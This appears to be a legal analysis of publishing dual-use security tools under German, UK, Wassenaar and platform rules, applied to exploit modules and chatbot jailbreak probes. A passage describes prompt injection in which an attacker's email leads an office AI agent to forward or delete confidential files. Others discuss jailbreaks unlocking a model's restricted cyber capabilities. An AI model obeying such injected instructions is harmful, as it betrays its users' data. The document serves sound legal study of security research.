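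Three people challenged section 202c in Germany's constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht): the manager of a penetration testing firm, a professor who gave security tools to his students, and a Linux user. The professor and the Linux user both named Nmap as a tool that might now be illegal. The court declined to hear the complaints in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) because none of the three faced a real risk of prosecution. It held that a program does not have a criminal purpose merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Its developer must have intended it for crime, and this intention must be visible in the program or, for example, in advertising clearly aimed at illegal uses. The judges pointed to counterfeiting law, where a good colour copier does not count as a forger's tool even though it can copy banknotes.

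The manager had also obtained actual malware from dubious forums for tests. The judges accepted this because his clients had agreed to the tests, and suggested that he document the agreement carefully. But they warned that a person with honest aims could still break the law by giving malware to people they had no reason to trust, while expecting and accepting that some of them would misuse it. Their example was posting it freely on the internet.

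The file server module is probably safe under this reading, because the tester wrote it for a framework that professionals use. A prosecutor might disagree if the tester had copied the exploit from a criminal's program and posted it almost unchanged.

The ban on tools is still disputed after the decision. In *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from the German Informatics Society, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) argue that the law should punish using a tool for a forbidden act, but not making or sharing it. The governing parties have promised legal certainty for security researchers, but the news site netzpolitik.org, in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, calls this a vague statement of intent.

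Petersen and colleagues also describe an IT specialist who was convicted after checking a serious flaw in a company's online shop software to protect its customers' data. The 2009 decision could hardly have helped him, because his offence was entering a protected system without permission.

### Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act

British law sets a lower threshold for suppliers. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit offences such as unauthorised access, even if the supplier does not want this. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier found that attacks had followed some Metasploit modules within a day. A tester who knew this might have trouble denying such a belief.

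The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, narrows the offence in practice. Under it, suspicion of misuse is not enough. Prosecutors should consider whether the developer made the tool solely for crime, and whether the supplier gave it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. They should also consider whether the tool is sold through legitimate channels, has many installations and is widely used for legitimate purposes.

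Metasploit easily passes most of these tests today, but version 1.0, with its 11 exploits and few users, would have had trouble passing them. A reader made the same point about "the next nmap" in a comment on *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The guidance protects established tools best, so the tester is probably safer contributing a module to Metasploit than publishing the same exploit as a new program.

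Rapid7 (2021) asked the government to exempt programs that have legitimate uses if their maker or supplier intends such uses. Rapid7 stood to benefit from the change because it owns Metasploit, but so did the volunteers who write modules.

### The Wassenaar controls

Export controls treat open publication in almost the opposite way. About 40 countries coordinate theirs through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and in 2013 they added controls on products related to *intrusion software*, which is roughly software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or run outside instructions. Many exploits fit this description. The controls cover programs built to generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

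The Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls exempt software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may obtain and pass on. A tester can therefore post an attack module publicly without an export licence, while a company selling a closed attack framework abroad may need one. British prosecutors, however, would count that public posting against the tester. The two rules have different targets, since Wassenaar's members were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

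Researchers complained that the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls on intrusion software might require a licence to explain a flaw privately to a foreign software maker, although publishing the explanation would not have required one. In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also limited the controls on software that operates intrusion software to command-and-control programs.

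### Is a jailbreak unauthorised access?

Article 6, section 202c and section 3A apply only to tools for particular computer crimes. If a jailbreak is not one of those crimes, the tester's probe is not a hacking tool under these laws, even if the chatbot's reply is harmful. All three laws predate modern chatbots, so applying them to a probe requires an argument by analogy.

Someone who runs a garak probe against an open-weight model on their own computer accesses nothing without permission. Probing a hosted chatbot is harder to classify. The Council of Europe says that just sending a message to a system does not count as "access", and that using a system open to the public is lawful. Under German law, the offence requires obtaining specially protected data, but a chatbot that complies with a jailbreak usually writes new text instead of opening a protected file.

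The British offence is broader. A person commits it by making a computer perform any function in order to reach a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Crown Prosecution Service discusses two cases that suggest different answers on whether jailbreaking is an offence. In the first, an employee who was allowed to see certain client accounts deliberately opened others. The House of Lords held that this could be a crime, but only if the employer had clearly defined the limits of her authority. A chatbot provider could argue that its terms of use define a customer's limits in the same way.

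In the second case, two police officers asked a computer operator to look something up for private reasons. The Lords thought it possible that nobody had gained unauthorised access, because the operator was allowed to answer such requests. A jailbreak is similar in that the user only asks the chatbot for something. However, a court might well reject the comparison, because a chatbot is a program that the user causes to run, not a person.

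Prompt injection is easier to fit under these laws. If an attacker's email made the office's agent forward confidential files, the attacker would have obtained protected data from someone else's system. Sending the email might not count as access, but getting the agent to open and forward the files probably would. If the agent deleted the files, the Convention's rule against damaging data would apply. A published probe for this attack is legally much closer to an exploit module, and its author would likewise need to show that it was meant for authorised testing.

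### GitHub and the AI providers

Metasploit, garak and PyRIT are all on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, so GitHub's rules can affect testers more directly than export controls can. In March 2021 the researcher Nguyen Jang posted an exploit on GitHub for flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's mail server. Microsoft had released patches eight days earlier, but criminals were attacking the many servers that still lacked them. GitHub removed the exploit, and some researchers accused it of protecting its owner's product. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, asked whether critics of publication also thought everyone who used Metasploit was an unskilled attacker.

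GitHub changed its policy that June. It now explicitly permits dual-use tools and research on exploits, but forbids using the site to directly support attacks, for example by delivering malware to victims. If criminals abuse a dual-use tool on a very large scale through GitHub, the company may restrict access to it. It usually does this by requiring visitors to log in, and removes the tool only as a last resort. Authors can appeal. The tester can therefore expect to keep the module online, except perhaps during a wave of attacks. The jailbreak probe is even less likely to be restricted, because the harms GitHub lists, such as downtime and data loss, do not include harmful text.

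Running a probe is riskier than publishing it, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have forbidden users to bypass safeguards. A tester could publish a probe lawfully and still lose an account for running it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Protection from suspension probably matters more to users of the scanner garak, because a scan looks like abuse and a company can stop the test by suspending the account, without going to court.

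In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, but it does not bind anyone else.

Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors to "decline prosecution" of good-faith security research. CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* quotes the definition, which covers testing or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. Testing for prompt injection fits this definition well, but testing whether a chatbot will write slurs might not. The policy does not stop a provider from suing the tester or closing their account.

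In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. By May 2026 the government had included the reform in its National Security Bill, according to The Record. But people briefed on the plans said most researchers would be no better off, The Record reported in *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. Even a generous defence for finding and reporting flaws might not cover a tester who publishes a tool for exploiting them.

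### Choosing who gets the tool

A maker can also release a tool only to people it trusts. The makers of Cobalt Strike tried this, but criminals removed the licence checks from copies and shared them. In March 2023 Microsoft, Cobalt Strike's owner Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organisations use to share security information, obtained a US court order against servers running these cracked copies. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation that reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. The providers had shut down 593 of them by the end of the week.

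Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. This is the company's own count, and some criminals may have moved to free tools such as AdaptixC2. Still, the restricted licence let Fortra and Microsoft base part of their case on copyright, because the criminals had no right to copy the program. Rapid7 could not do this with Metasploit, whose open licence lets anyone copy it.

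OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI can withdraw this access more easily than Fortra can withdraw Cobalt Strike, because the testers use Astra on computers that OpenAI controls and never receive a copy. If a tester abuses it, OpenAI can close the account. Fortra has to find each server that runs a cracked copy and persuade a provider or a court to act. Even then, the criminal who ran it can install the same copy on another server.

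Hosted access has its own weaknesses. OpenAI cannot take back an exploit that Astra has already written, and criminals can steal a legitimate customer's keys, as Storm-2139 did. A jailbreak might also make the public version do some of what OpenAI reserves for its testers. If the tester's probe contained such a jailbreak, publishing it would resemble publishing a crack for Cobalt Strike, except that OpenAI could block the jailbreak for all users. OpenAI would lose that advantage if someone stole the model's parameters, because the thief could run and copy Astra without permission.
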